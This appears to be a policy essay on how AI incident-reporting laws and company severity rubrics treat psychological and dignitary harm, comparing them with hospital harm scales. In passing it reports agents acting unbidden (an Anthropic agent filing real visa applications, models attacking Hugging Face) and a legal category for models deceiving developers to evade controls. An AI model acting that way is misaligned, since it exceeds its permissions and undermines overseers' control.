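Companies must report some AI incidents by a legal deadline, which usually runs from the moment the company becomes aware of the incident. The first to know may be the employee who reads complaints. She can't ask a lawyer about every complaint, so the company has to tell her beforehand which facts make an incident reportable. The simplest place to list those facts is the severity rubric.

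Suppose a company gives its highest severity level to every incident it must report. If the law covers deaths and hospital admissions, staff learn to look for those. A false accusation that the company doesn't have to report keeps its old level, and in a busy week it waits longer because staff handle the reportable incidents first. California law may have influenced OpenAI's governance framework in this way, since the framework's threshold for deaths and losses closely resembles the legal one. Most internal scales are unpublished, so outsiders can't tell how often companies copy legal thresholds into them.

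Mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI is recent. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that by July 2025 only China and the European Union required it. California and New York have since passed reporting laws.

### The EU's definition of a serious incident

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, roughly the companies that develop them, to report serious incidents to national authorities within deadlines set by Article 73. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm.

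| Kind of harm | Latest time to report |
|---|---|
| Death, or serious harm to a person's health | 10 days for a death, otherwise 15 |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights | 15 days |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |

The two-day limit also applies to a serious incident that is a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states. A company might therefore have two days to report discrimination across Europe and ten to report a death. The deadlines probably reflect how quickly a regulator may need to step in, so they would be a poor measure of severity.

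### When mental illness counts

The Act does not specify whether "health" includes mental health, but the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) does include it. Its examples of serious harm to health include a "serious psychological disease", which it defines as one that keeps a person from significant life activities, including day-to-day functioning. It also lists any condition that puts someone in hospital, and does not distinguish psychiatric hospitalization from other kinds.

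Staff could apply this test without measuring how much someone suffered. A man who stops going to work because a chatbot has convinced him that his colleagues are poisoning him probably meets it, while a user who sleeps badly for a week after an upsetting conversation probably doesn't.

The threshold still seems lower for physical harm than for psychological harm. A temporary impairment of a body structure or function counts as serious, which on a plain reading includes a broken wrist that heals in six weeks. Six weeks of severe anxiety would count only if it amounted to a disease and disrupted the person's daily life. The Commission gives these as examples of what serious harm "can include", so a company could still report anxiety that didn't meet those conditions, but it would have less reason to think it was required to.

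### Rights violations have to be large

The part of the definition about fundamental rights could cover much of the remaining non-physical harm, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects human dignity, mental integrity, private life and freedom from discrimination. Of the definition's four parts, only this one does not contain the word "serious", so on a literal reading the unlawful rejection of one job applicant would meet the definition.

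The Commission rejects that reading. In its view, companies should report only infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale". It gives three examples:

- a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender
- a credit scoring system that excludes people with names from a certain region or who live in certain neighbourhoods
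- a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of particular ethnic backgrounds.

The Commission argues that the reporting duty is for serious incidents, and that without a filter authorities would receive reports that need no action. That aim is sensible, but the filter makes scale a requirement for harms to rights and not for harms to health. A company must report an incident that puts one person in hospital, but if police jail a man for a week after a mistaken face recognition match, the company that built the system may not have to report it unless the mistake is part of a pattern.

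The threshold for serious property damage is also lower. The Commission counts damage as serious if the owner can no longer use the property as intended and the damage exceeds 5% of the purchase price. It adds that the scale of the harm and its monetary value generally matter, so an authority might not count damage to a cheap machine as serious. Even so, the destruction of a delivery van could qualify more easily than a single act of racial discrimination.

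The draft isn't entirely consistent about this. The Commission illustrates indirect harm with a credit scoring system that wrongly flags one person as unreliable, leading a lender to refuse a loan. That case fits neither the health nor the property category, and one refused loan is not large-scale. The Commission may have meant only to explain causation, but a compliance officer could reasonably cite the example as a reason to report.

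In some sectors, rights violations are the only incidents that companies must report under the AI Act. Makers of medical devices, for example, already report injuries under other EU law, so the Act adds only a duty to report infringements of rights. The Commission applies the same approach to banks, citing a lending model that uses postcodes and systematically rejects people from minority neighbourhoods. A bank's rubric would therefore need a category for discrimination even if its staff never expected the model to injure anyone.

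### When the duty begins

The European Commission took comments on its draft guidance until 7 November 2025, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). Later that month, its proposal to amend the Act still listed guidance on serious incidents as under preparation. The narrow reading of rights is therefore the Commission's draft opinion, and a court could disagree with it.

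The Commission originally expected the reporting rules to apply from August 2026. A July 2026 regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the main rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. The regulation did not postpone Article 73, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply yet, so providers probably have nothing to report under that article.

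If a company puts a hiring filter on the market before December 2027, the high-risk rules apply to it only once the company significantly changes the filter's design. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

### The largest general-purpose models

A second duty already applies under Article 55, which requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (broadly the most capable ones) to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". These models power chatbots such as ChatGPT, which are not normally high-risk systems.

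The Act leaves the details to a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the reporting rules. Signatories send a first report within two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. They have 15 days for serious harm to health, infringements of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

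Under the code, harm to health can be mental or physical. The Commission's reporting template also covers both, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal. A chatbot company that signed the code therefore needs a way to recognise serious mental harm during triage. For example, OpenAI could miss a reporting deadline if an employee rates a psychiatric admission as minor.

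As far as the public record shows, companies have used this channel mainly for other kinds of incidents. Herbosch (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that OpenAI told the AI Office about its models' attack on Hugging Face. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the questions focused on how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. Neither account mentions a report about a user's mental health, though companies could have filed some confidentially.

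### A ban without its own reporting duty

The same July 2026 regulation banned AI systems that make realistic intimate pictures of identifiable people without their consent and systems that make child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers systems designed for the purpose and systems that foreseeably produce such pictures because their providers have not installed adequate safeguards.

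In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers call such pictures sexual violence and abuse, and justify the ban by citing victims' "human dignity, personal autonomy, integrity and private life" and lasting psychological harm. Companies that break the ban face the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. The EU therefore treats this harm to dignity as one of the most serious harms an AI system can cause.

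But the ban does not require anyone to report an incident. A company might still have to report one under Article 55 if its picture generator used a model with systemic risk, because the ban is EU law that protects fundamental rights. An incident like the thousands of sexualised Grok pictures would presumably count as large-scale. One picture of one woman probably wouldn't, although the regulation protects each victim.

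### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American law on incidents involving the most powerful models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

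Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, and 24 hours to alert an authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious physical injury. There are four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
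- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Distress does not qualify under any of these kinds of incident, however many people feel it. If a developer lost control of a model that then sent fake nudes of every pupil in a city to their classmates, the third kind would apply only if somebody was physically hurt. Under the fourth kind, an incident in which a model tricked its developer can be reportable even if nobody has been harmed. SB 53 therefore covers physical catastrophes and warning signs of them.

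The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 concerned the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. Amendments agreed with the governor brought it close to SB 53, although companies have 72 hours to report instead of SB 53's 15 days. It takes effect in January 2027. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) criticise the use of training resources to determine which models the law covers. They would prefer criteria such as how independently a system acts and where people use it. Their argument is mostly about AI agents, but it is also relevant to distress, because a cheap companion app for teenagers may do more psychological harm than a huge model that writes software.

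In October 2026, three US federal agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of advanced AI agents. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that should have filled in a practice form but submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the real State Department website. This looks like a control incident, even though none of the applications were processed. A chatbot that humiliates a user while staying within its operator's controls would not be one.

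### California's yearly count

California also has a law written for psychological harm, SB 243. It covers companion chatbots, which give human-like answers and can meet a user's social needs. Since January 2026, operators have had to maintain a procedure for keeping these chatbots from producing content about suicide and self-harm, and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many referrals they made in the previous calendar year. They must also describe how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts.

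This is a statistic about users rather than an incident report, and it has no severity threshold. It suits an ongoing condition because nobody has to date the harm or prove what caused it. But a referral is the chatbot's correct response, so a high number could be a good sign. The count may miss the most important cases, in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm. It also leaves out delusions and dependence if the user never mentions either.

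### Two broader definitions

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, defines a serious AI incident much as the EU does, and the Commission says it tries to align with the OECD where possible. The OECD's definition requires "a serious violation of human rights", or a serious breach of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights, but unlike the EU's, it does not require the harm to be large in scale. That difference could decide individual cases, such as that of the man whom police wrongly jailed for a week, which would probably count as serious under the OECD's wording.

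The OECD's definition also includes serious harm to "communities", which the EU's leaves out. The OECD's framework for reporting incidents lists psychological and reputational harm as separate types. Neither OECD document requires companies to report anything, so the OECD can define harm broadly.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires a company that suffers a personal data breach to tell the regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, the company must generally tell the people affected as well. The law's preamble lists a broad range of harms, including discrimination, damage to reputation, loss of confidentiality and "any other significant economic or social disadvantage". A breach can be reportable even if it affects only one person. For example, a clinic that emails a patient's HIV result to her employer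 would almost certainly have to report it.

The GDPR's reporting rule covers many kinds of harm, but only when they result from a data breach, which is a security failure that destroys, alters, loses or exposes personal data. If an AI system harms someone's reputation without such a failure, the company has no breach to report. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that companies should have to report only high-risk breaches to regulators, and should have 96 hours to do so.

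### Three cases

In the first case, a chatbot falsely calls the school caretaker a convicted criminal. In the second, CV-sorting software sold to 200 employers marks down women, and about 9,000 of them miss out on interviews. In the third, a woman with no history of mental illness talks to a general-purpose chatbot every night for six weeks. It agrees that her neighbours are spying on her, and she spends ten days in a psychiatric hospital.

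| Rule | False accusation | Hiring filter | Psychiatric crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | No | Yes, once the rules apply | No |
| AI Act and code of practice, largest models | Probably not | Only if such a model runs the filter | Yes, if the chatbot probably caused it |
| SB 53 and RAISE | No | No | No |
| SB 243 | No | No | Only in a yearly count, if she got a referral |
| Federal practices | No | No | No |
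| GDPR breach notification | No | No | No |
| OECD definition, with no duty to report | Perhaps serious | Serious | Serious |

**The false accusation.** Article 73 does not apply because an ordinary chatbot is not a high-risk system. Article 55 might apply if an infringement of EU law caused the harm. Defamation law is mostly national, but the GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate. The privacy group noyb relied on that rule in 2025, when it complained to Norway's regulator that ChatGPT had described an innocent man as the murderer of his children. Even if the rule covers the caretaker, the Commission would probably want an infringement on a large scale, and he is only one person. The duty to report would be clearer if a hacker had altered the caretaker's record in a company's database. That would be a data breach, which the company would probably have to report within 72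 hours.

The European Commission's *AI Act* confirms that software that sorts CVs is high-risk, and the Commission lists excluding candidates by gender as an example of a reportable infringement. This is the clearest case of a non-physical harm that a company will have to report. But the reporting deadline starts only when the provider becomes aware of the problem, and rejected applicants rarely know why they were turned down. Employers hold the hiring data, and the Commission expects an employer that identifies a serious incident to tell the provider within 24 hours. If nobody compares the results for men and women, however, the deadline may never start. None of the American laws above requires a report, although women in the United States could sue for discrimination.

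The woman's hospital stay for a psychiatric crisis would count as serious harm to health. If the chatbot runs on a model with systemic risk and she lives in the EU, its provider probably has 15 days to report, so the code of practice matters more here than in the other cases. Causation is hard to establish. For high-risk systems, the Commission asks whether the harm would probably not have happened without the incident, and an AI Office official might ask the same here. The company has her messages but not her medical history, and it may not know about the hospital stay unless her family writes in. If she lives in California and never mentioned suicide, her case won't appear in any report.

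### The case for narrow thresholds

Companies want to know exactly when a reporting deadline starts. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that many in industry have criticized terms in the EU's definition as vague or undefined. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, an academic article, raises the related question of how to judge consistently when an incident becomes serious. Everyone can agree that a person has died, but if the law required reports of "serious humiliation", a cautious company might report every rude answer and a bold one might report nothing, so regulators would learn mostly how cautious each company is.

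Regulators also have limited time. European data protection authorities receive hundreds of breach notifications a day, many of them about minor mistakes. An AI Office that received every complaint of distress could miss a report of a stolen model. People who suffer non-physical harm also often have other remedies. The caretaker can sue for defamation, and a rejected applicant can complain to an equality body. Nobody can sue effectively after a catastrophe that kills thousands, which is a good reason for a law like SB 53 to concentrate on preventing one.

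A reporting trigger can be clear without being physical. A hospital can confirm a psychiatric admission as easily as a broken leg, so SB 53 could have included psychiatric admissions without becoming vaguer, at least where a developer had lost control of a model. A state can also collect figures once a year, as under SB 243, without making officials read thousands of urgent reports. Lawsuits are a limited substitute for reporting because they help only people who know what happened to them and can afford a lawyer.

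The Commission's large-scale requirement is harder to defend. The first aim it states for the reporting system is to provide an early warning that helps authorities "identify potentially harmful patterns". A pattern of discrimination usually starts as a few cases that look unrelated, perhaps at different employers. If providers report only what they already know to be widespread, authorities will learn of such patterns late. A short periodic summary of rights complaints would reveal patterns with much less work than reports of single cases, which the Commission could reasonably say would overwhelm authorities.

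Wider duties could also discourage reporting. Hoefer points out that a candid report is as useful to a plaintiff as to an engineer, and Matias and Zhang argue that RAISE already gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. According to act legal, the Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but a family's lawyer could still ask for a copy. A company that must report every psychiatric crisis it becomes aware of might decide to look for fewer of them. This risk is greater for psychological harm than for deaths, which are difficult to overlook, so a broader threshold would probably need a separate duty to look for such harm.

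## Can psychological and dignitary harm be graded reliably?

A company can have good reasons to rate distress and humiliation below bodily injury, or to leave them unrated. Staff can't see distress the way a doctor sees a broken arm. Distress usually has several causes, and a chatbot may be the smallest. The same insult may upset one person for a month and amuse another. Most people who are badly upset recover, while death is permanent. If one employee would give a complaint a 1 and the next would give it a 3, the rating depends mostly on who handles the complaint.

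Hospitals face the same objections because they sometimes injure, frighten and humiliate people. Hospital staff in England now grade a patient's distress separately from any injury.

### Two scales in English hospitals

Under NHS England's *Policy guidance on recording patient safety events and levels of harm*, staff who record an incident involving a patient must choose separate levels for physical and psychological harm. The previous system had a single level for both. NHS England, which oversees the health service, introduced separate levels after feedback from staff, patients and families.

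| Level | Physical harm | Psychological harm |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Extra observation or minor treatment, with no effect on independence | Distress that needs at most one visit to a doctor or clinic, or disturbs normal activities for a few days at most |
| Moderate | Further treatment for less than six months, or less than two extra weeks in hospital | Treatment for less than six months, or a new or worse mental illness with recovery expected in that time |
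| Severe | Permanent harm, a life-saving intervention, or lost independence for six months or more | Treatment, disruption or mental illness that lasts more than six months |
| Fatal | A death to which the incident may have contributed | No such level |

The levels of psychological harm depend on how the distress affects the patient's life, which staff can assess without measuring how bad the patient feels. Staff don't need a diagnosis or mental health training to choose a level, and they can change it later. NHS England advises them to discuss the level with the patient where practical. Beaumont (2026), in *Harm grading in patient safety investigations*, argues that seeking patients' views gives more confidence that the level reflects what they experienced.

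Moderate harm on either the physical or the psychological scale triggers the Duty of Candour, a hospital's legal duty to tell the patient what went wrong and apologise. A hospital therefore owes an explanation to a patient with a bruise and eight months of panic attacks, just as it does to one with a broken hip. The guidance covers faulty AI tools used in patient care, so some AI incidents in England already receive a grade for psychological harm.

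However, NHS England still has "low confidence" in the psychological grading while staff get used to it, and still calls the field experimental. For that reason, its *Quarter 4 2025/26 (January, February, March 2026)* (2026) gives physical harm levels for 739,846 incidents but omits the psychological ones. *Quarter 4 2024/25 (January, February, March 2025)* gave the same reason a year earlier.

Some of the trouble may come from the wording of the definitions. Physical harm is low only if it meets all five conditions for that level, but psychological harm is low if it meets any one of three. A patient who needs a year of therapy but never receives a diagnosis fits the definitions of both severe harm, because of the therapy, and low harm, because there is no diagnosis. Most staff would presumably choose severe. Staff also have to choose "no psychological harm" if they aren't aware of any, so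 that level includes both patients who were fine and patients nobody asked about it.

### How well people agree about ordinary medical harm

Distrust of the psychological levels would be a stronger reason not to grade distress if people agreed well about other kinds of harm. Many US hospitals use harm scales from the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). *The reliability of AHRQ Common Format Harm Scales* (2015) reports two surveys in which hospital quality and safety managers rated written scenarios. The first survey went to 921 managers and the second, on a revised scale, to 13,280.

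Agreement was moderate on both scales, with a kappa of 0.51 for the old and 0.47 for the new (1 is perfect agreement). In three of the nine scenarios, fewer than 60% of respondents chose the same level. Even among more experienced raters, kappa on the new scale was only 0.58. Managers using the new scale had trouble telling moderate harm from mild or severe harm. AHRQ PSNet (2015) summarises a separate study in which nurses agreed relatively poorly about scenarios such as a medication error.

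Hospitals use these levels anyway, because a rough order is better than treating every incident alike. A company that refuses to grade distress because ratings vary would need to show that raters disagree much more about distress than about injuries. NHS England may have the records to test this, but it has published no such comparison. Unreliability is still a reason to check ratings of every kind of harm, but it doesn't justify leaving one kind out.

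### Grading disrespect

Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston, went further than the NHS and began to investigate disrespect as a kind of preventable harm. *Emotional harm from disrespect* (Sokol-Hessner, Folcarelli and Sands, 2015) describes two cases. In one, a woman with cancer phoned her specialist, who was unavailable, and a colleague reading from her file told her that the cancer was untreatable, which nobody had told her before. In the other, a hospital gave the wrong body to a funeral home, which embalmed it before anyone noticed.

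They define dignity as the unconditional value of every human being, and respect as the actions that protect it. They rated the phone call as severe because its effects were permanent and the doctor's conduct fell far below accepted standards. They classed the mishandled body as a "never event", a term hospitals use for errors such as operating on the wrong body part.

In 2015 they had no general scale. They suggested starting with cases where patients, families and staff all agreed the harm was severe, and left "transparent and reproducible" methods to future work. According to KevinMD (2017), the hospital later had a working group that scored the severity of every complaint about disrespect and looked for root causes, as it would after a physical injury.

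In *Culture of Safety and Non-Physical Harm from Disrespect*, Walia (2024) applied the hospital's scheme for prioritising complaints to eight hospitals in Oregon. The scheme sorts facts about a complaint into three groups.

- High risk factors include reckless or intentional behaviour, mishandling a body, and harm to a patient who regularly experiences inequities. They also include risks to the hospital, such as a malpractice claim or damage to its reputation.
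- Moderate risk factors include several kinds of harm at once, a run of bad experiences, and problems that nobody can fix. Another is that the patient describes the experience as "disrespect" or "indignity".
- Low risk factors include questions about a bill, and effects that the patient describes as minimal or short-lived.

A complaint gets a detailed review if it has one factor rated high or two rated moderate. Walia selected 352 of 1,037 complaints from 2021. The scheme is workable, but it is more a way of choosing cases to investigate than a measure of harm. It combines what happened to the patient with what might happen to the hospital, much like an enterprise risk matrix.

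One result bears directly on whether distress is hard to observe. Walia noted how much information the hospitals had recorded about each complaint.

| Detail in the record | Complaints | Selected for review |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 784 | 20% |
| Medium | 214 | 73% |
| High | 39 | 100% |

Worse cases may have had fuller records, which would explain part of the pattern. But Walia also found that staff often toned complaints down. A summary might say that a patient "was upset with their stay", while the patient's own letter described a "dehumanizing" experience or said they felt humiliated. In such cases the hospital had evidence of distress but lost it when staff typed up the complaint. An AI company could easily do the same by filing a long, frightened message under "incorrect output".

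Walia coded the complaints, so we can't tell from these figures whether a second person would have selected the same 352. The scores also depend on the words patients use. Walia recommends adding words such as "traumatizing" and "degrading" to the moderate factor about disrespect, because patients used them so often. Even with those words added, complaints from articulate patients will probably score higher than two-line complaints written in a second language.

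### Mixed causes

A chatbot that agreed with a man's delusion that his neighbours were spying on him may be one of many causes of his illness, along with lack of sleep, drugs and a family history of psychosis. It seems unfair to rate the harm as if the chatbot had caused the whole illness.

NHS England deals with a similar problem by asking staff to grade how bad an outcome was and, in a separate question, how much the incident contributed to it. If a patient falls on a ward and breaks a hip, the harm is usually graded as severe, even if a review finds nothing wrong with the care. If staff later decide that an incident probably had nothing to do with a death, they can lower the harm level.

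This works less well for a chatbot company, which rarely has a user's medical history. The company can still rate the man's illness as grave and record that it doesn't know how much the chatbot contributed. For psychological harm, that uncertainty will often be permanent, and a company could reasonably treat the rating as provisional.

The objection that causes are uncertain is much weaker for the other non-physical harms. If an image generator makes a fake nude from a woman's photograph, the image exists because the system made it, and her earlier state of mind is irrelevant. The same is true when an AI summary includes a false claim that someone was convicted of a crime. Uncertain causes therefore justify caution in rating delusions and depression, but they are hardly a reason to rate degradation or defamation low.

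### Different reactions

Physical responses to injury vary between people, as psychological responses do. NHS England notes that most inpatients who break a hip are unlikely to regain their former mobility, but a few recover after a long stay and a few die. Staff grade the harm by what happened to the particular patient. Courts in England and the United States similarly hold that someone who wrongly injures a person with an unusually thin skull must pay for the whole injury, even if an ordinary person would have suffered only a bump.

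Grading harm by its actual effect solves one problem, but it makes the severity of the same act depend on who the victim is. Suppose two women find fake nudes of themselves online. One has panic attacks for a year. The other, who has put up with harassment since school, is unbothered and goes to work as usual. On the NHS scale, the first has suffered severe harm and the second none. Many people would accept those grades as a measure of the women's distress, but not of how badly someone treated them. A company's incidents would also be graded as less severe if the victims had come to expect poor treatment.

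People also differ in how readily they report harm. Sokol-Hessner and colleagues warn that frail people, poor people and those who speak little English may be especially reluctant to complain. A low severity rating can therefore mean that the harm was slight, that the victim was resilient, or that the victim did not complain.

Triage staff also rate most incidents before anyone knows the effect, so they have to guess how a typical person would react. Doctors have decades of records to help them predict the effects of a broken wrist, but a company rating a chatbot's false accusation of child abuse would have little beyond common sense and its own past complaints. This part of the objection stands until companies follow up with the people who complain.

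### Effects that fade

There is good evidence that most people cope with terrible events. *Trajectories of resilience and dysfunction following potential trauma* (Galatzer-Levy, Huang and Bonanno, 2018) reviewed 54 studies of people who had lived through events such as disasters, bereavement and serious injury. On average, about two-thirds showed little lasting disruption, about a fifth recovered over time, and about a tenth remained unwell.

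A company could fairly conclude that one frightening chatbot conversation will do most users no lasting harm and still include it on a severity scale, since these scales include fractures, which usually heal too. The evidence supports grading by duration, as NHS England does with its six-month limit. It also means the rare lasting case deserves a much higher level than the usual one.

The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates how much health the world loses to each illness and injury, puts mental and physical conditions on one scale. Each condition has a disability weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (equivalent to death). The weights below come from *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues, 2015), and later rounds of the study kept using them.

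| Condition | Disability weight |
|---|---|
| Broken forearm, short term | 0.028 |
| Mild depression | 0.145 |
| Broken hip, short term | 0.258 |
| Severe anxiety | 0.523 |
| Spinal cord injury at the neck, with treatment | 0.589 |
| Severe depression | 0.658 |

Severe depression has a slightly higher weight than a treated injury that paralyses someone from the neck down. Their uncertainty ranges overlap widely (0.477 to 0.807 for the depression, 0.415 to 0.748 for the injury), so their order is uncertain, but both reliably rank above a broken forearm.

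The researchers obtained the weights in three steps.

1. They showed members of the public short descriptions of two imaginary people, each with a different health problem, and asked which person was healthier. Nearly 61,000 people in nine countries and an open web survey took part.
2. They used a statistical model to place the conditions along a line. If almost everyone judged one condition worse than another, the two ended up far apart. If answers split evenly, they ended up close together.
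3. They fixed the ends of the line with a different kind of question, in which people compared preventing many cases of a lasting illness with preventing a smaller number of deaths.

The healthy time lost to a condition is its weight multiplied by how long it lasts. Six weeks with a broken forearm means a loss of about 1.2 days of healthy life, and six weeks of severe anxiety means a loss of about 22. Under the European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents, the fracture would apparently qualify as serious harm to health more readily than the anxiety, which reverses the order given by this measure.

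The surveys also suggest that people agree more when comparing conditions than the hospital studies imply. In the first round, each survey's results correlated at 0.9 or higher with the combined results, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75. These correlations are between averages, which hide a good deal of disagreement between individuals. Still, choosing the worse of two conditions is probably easier than deciding whether one of them is "moderate".

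The weights in the Global Burden of Disease study cover only loss of health, because the researchers deliberately left out lost income and other effects on welfare. Humiliation counts only if it makes someone ill, and a ruined reputation doesn't count at all. The study therefore gives strong evidence that people can rank mental illness against injury, but it gives no evidence about how they would rank an indignity.

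### Death cannot be undone

The best reason for ranking physical harm first is that few people would dispute that a death belongs at the top of a severity scale. But this reason applies to very few incidents. In the NHS figures for early 2026, 0.56% of graded incidents were fatal, and 94.2% involved low physical harm or none. Most of the time, staff are comparing a humiliation with a minor injury such as a bruise.

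CNIL, the French data protection regulator, holds that non-physical harm can be permanent, as physical harm can. Its guide for organisations that handle personal data, *Privacy Impact Assessment: Knowledge Bases* (2018), sets four levels of severity based on how easily people could overcome the consequences, and gives bodily, material and moral examples of each. The table paraphrases a few.

| Level | Bodily | Material | Moral |
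|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Passing headaches | Time lost repeating paperwork | Mere annoyance |
| Limited | Minor illness | Unexpected costs, a missed promotion | A tarnished reputation, intimidation on social networks |
| Significant | Injury from an assault | Loss of a job or home | Depression, cyberbullying, a sense that one's basic rights were violated |
| Maximum | Death, permanent injury | Heavy debts, inability to work | Permanent mental illness, loss of family ties |

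On CNIL's scale, the damage to the falsely accused school caretaker's reputation would be rated "limited". The rating would rise to "significant" if he became depressed or lost his job. Unlike most of the scales that AI companies have borrowed from, CNIL's has a level for each of these harms.

The guide's top level includes both death and heavy debts, which makes it too broad for a company deciding which incident to handle first. Organisations also use the guide before an incident, to estimate the harm that a data leak or misuse could cause. Its examples show that a regulator was willing to put moral and physical harms at the same level, but not that two people using the guide would grade a harm the same way.

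### Dignity without distress

The NHS scale and the disability weights miss some dignitary harms. *Patient Safety and the Question of Dignitary Harms* (Mitchell, Cribb and Entwistle, 2023) gives the example of hospital staff who leave the curtains open while washing a comatose patient. The patient feels no distress and will never know, so the incident rates as "no psychological harm" on the NHS scale.

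The most serious argument for leaving such cases ungraded comes from the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account of harm, which Mitchell and colleagues examine. Feinberg held that harming people means wrongfully setting back their interests, such as health, emotional stability or a project they care about. He considered shame, anger and embarrassment unpleasant, but not harms unless they lead to something worse, such as a breakdown. On this view, the curtain is bad manners and possibly a wrong, but it causes no harm that could be graded.

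One reply is that people have an interest in being treated as equals, whether or not they notice when they aren't. Mitchell and colleagues cite another philosopher, Simpson, who objects that treating someone as inferior is different from making them inferior. A single racist remark expresses contempt, but it may not change its target's standing in the community.

Simpson's distinction is useful for AI incidents. A chatbot that insults one user in private probably doesn't change his standing. But when thousands of people use an image generator to make fake nude images of their female classmates and colleagues, the women's standing plausibly falls, because others start to see them as acceptable targets. A company could therefore accept Simpson's point and still rate the second case high.

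Mitchell and colleagues conclude that dignitary harms in health care are at least sometimes genuine, preventable harms, but they are more cautious about making patient safety teams responsible for them. Safety work traditionally secures a minimum standard of care, and including every slight could change its purpose. AI companies have the same worry about their incident teams. It is partly justified, because a team that treats each rude answer as an emergency will respond more slowly to real emergencies.

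The Boston hospital grades indignities by conduct, so it can rate an incident even when the patient felt no distress. Its staff decided in advance that releasing the wrong body from the morgue is among the worst things a hospital can do. A rule like this is easy to apply consistently, at least in flagrant cases. Many indignities are less flagrant, such as dismissive remarks and careless exposure, and no research on any of these scales shows that raters agree on how serious those are.

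### Whose judgement counts?

Raters differ in what they consider harmful. In *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale*, McGrath and Haslam ran three studies, of 350, 301 and 341 people, to test a questionnaire that measures how wide a range of events a person counts as bullying, prejudice, trauma or mental disorder. People differed consistently enough for the researchers to treat this breadth as a trait. In *The Words Can Harm Scale*, Pratt, Jones and colleagues (2026) measured a related belief, that words can cause lasting psychological harm, in a nationally representative sample of 956 people. An employee who strongly holds that belief will probably rate a cruel chatbot message as more severe than a colleague who doesn't, even if both read the same rubric.

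Judgements of severity also vary by country. *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,696 internet users in eight countries. In every country, perceived severity rose roughly exponentially from the mildest kinds of content to the worst, but people in different countries rated different content as the most severe. A company's single worldwide rubric will therefore match judgements in some countries better than in others, and will probably match them best in the country where the company wrote it.

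The steep curve also suggests that people see the worst content as many times worse than merely bad content, which someone who reads levels 1 to 4 as equal steps will miss.

Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues (2021) studied the reasons for such judgements in *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online*. Over ten months they interviewed 52 people and had them sort cards describing harmful content by severity. They grouped the harms as physical, emotional, relational and financial, and found eight considerations that made a harm seem more or less severe. These included the intent behind the content, the vulnerability of the person harmed, how many people it reached and how urgent it was. Company rubrics usually include the number of people reached but seldom the victim's vulnerability. They often include urgency too, although it is properly a measure of priority rather than severity.

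People at risk of a harm tend to see more of it. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) had 17,280 Americans rate comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. LGBTQ people, young adults and anyone who had previously suffered harassment were more likely to call a random comment toxic. The ratings alone can't show whether these groups are oversensitive or recognise threats that others miss, because there is no independent measure of how toxic a comment is. Either way, a majority vote will usually override the judgement of the people most often targeted.

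Experts and the public disagree about some AI harms but not others. In 2025 the Pew Research Center published surveys of 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts.

| Highly concerned about | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Bias in decisions made by AI | 55% | 55% |
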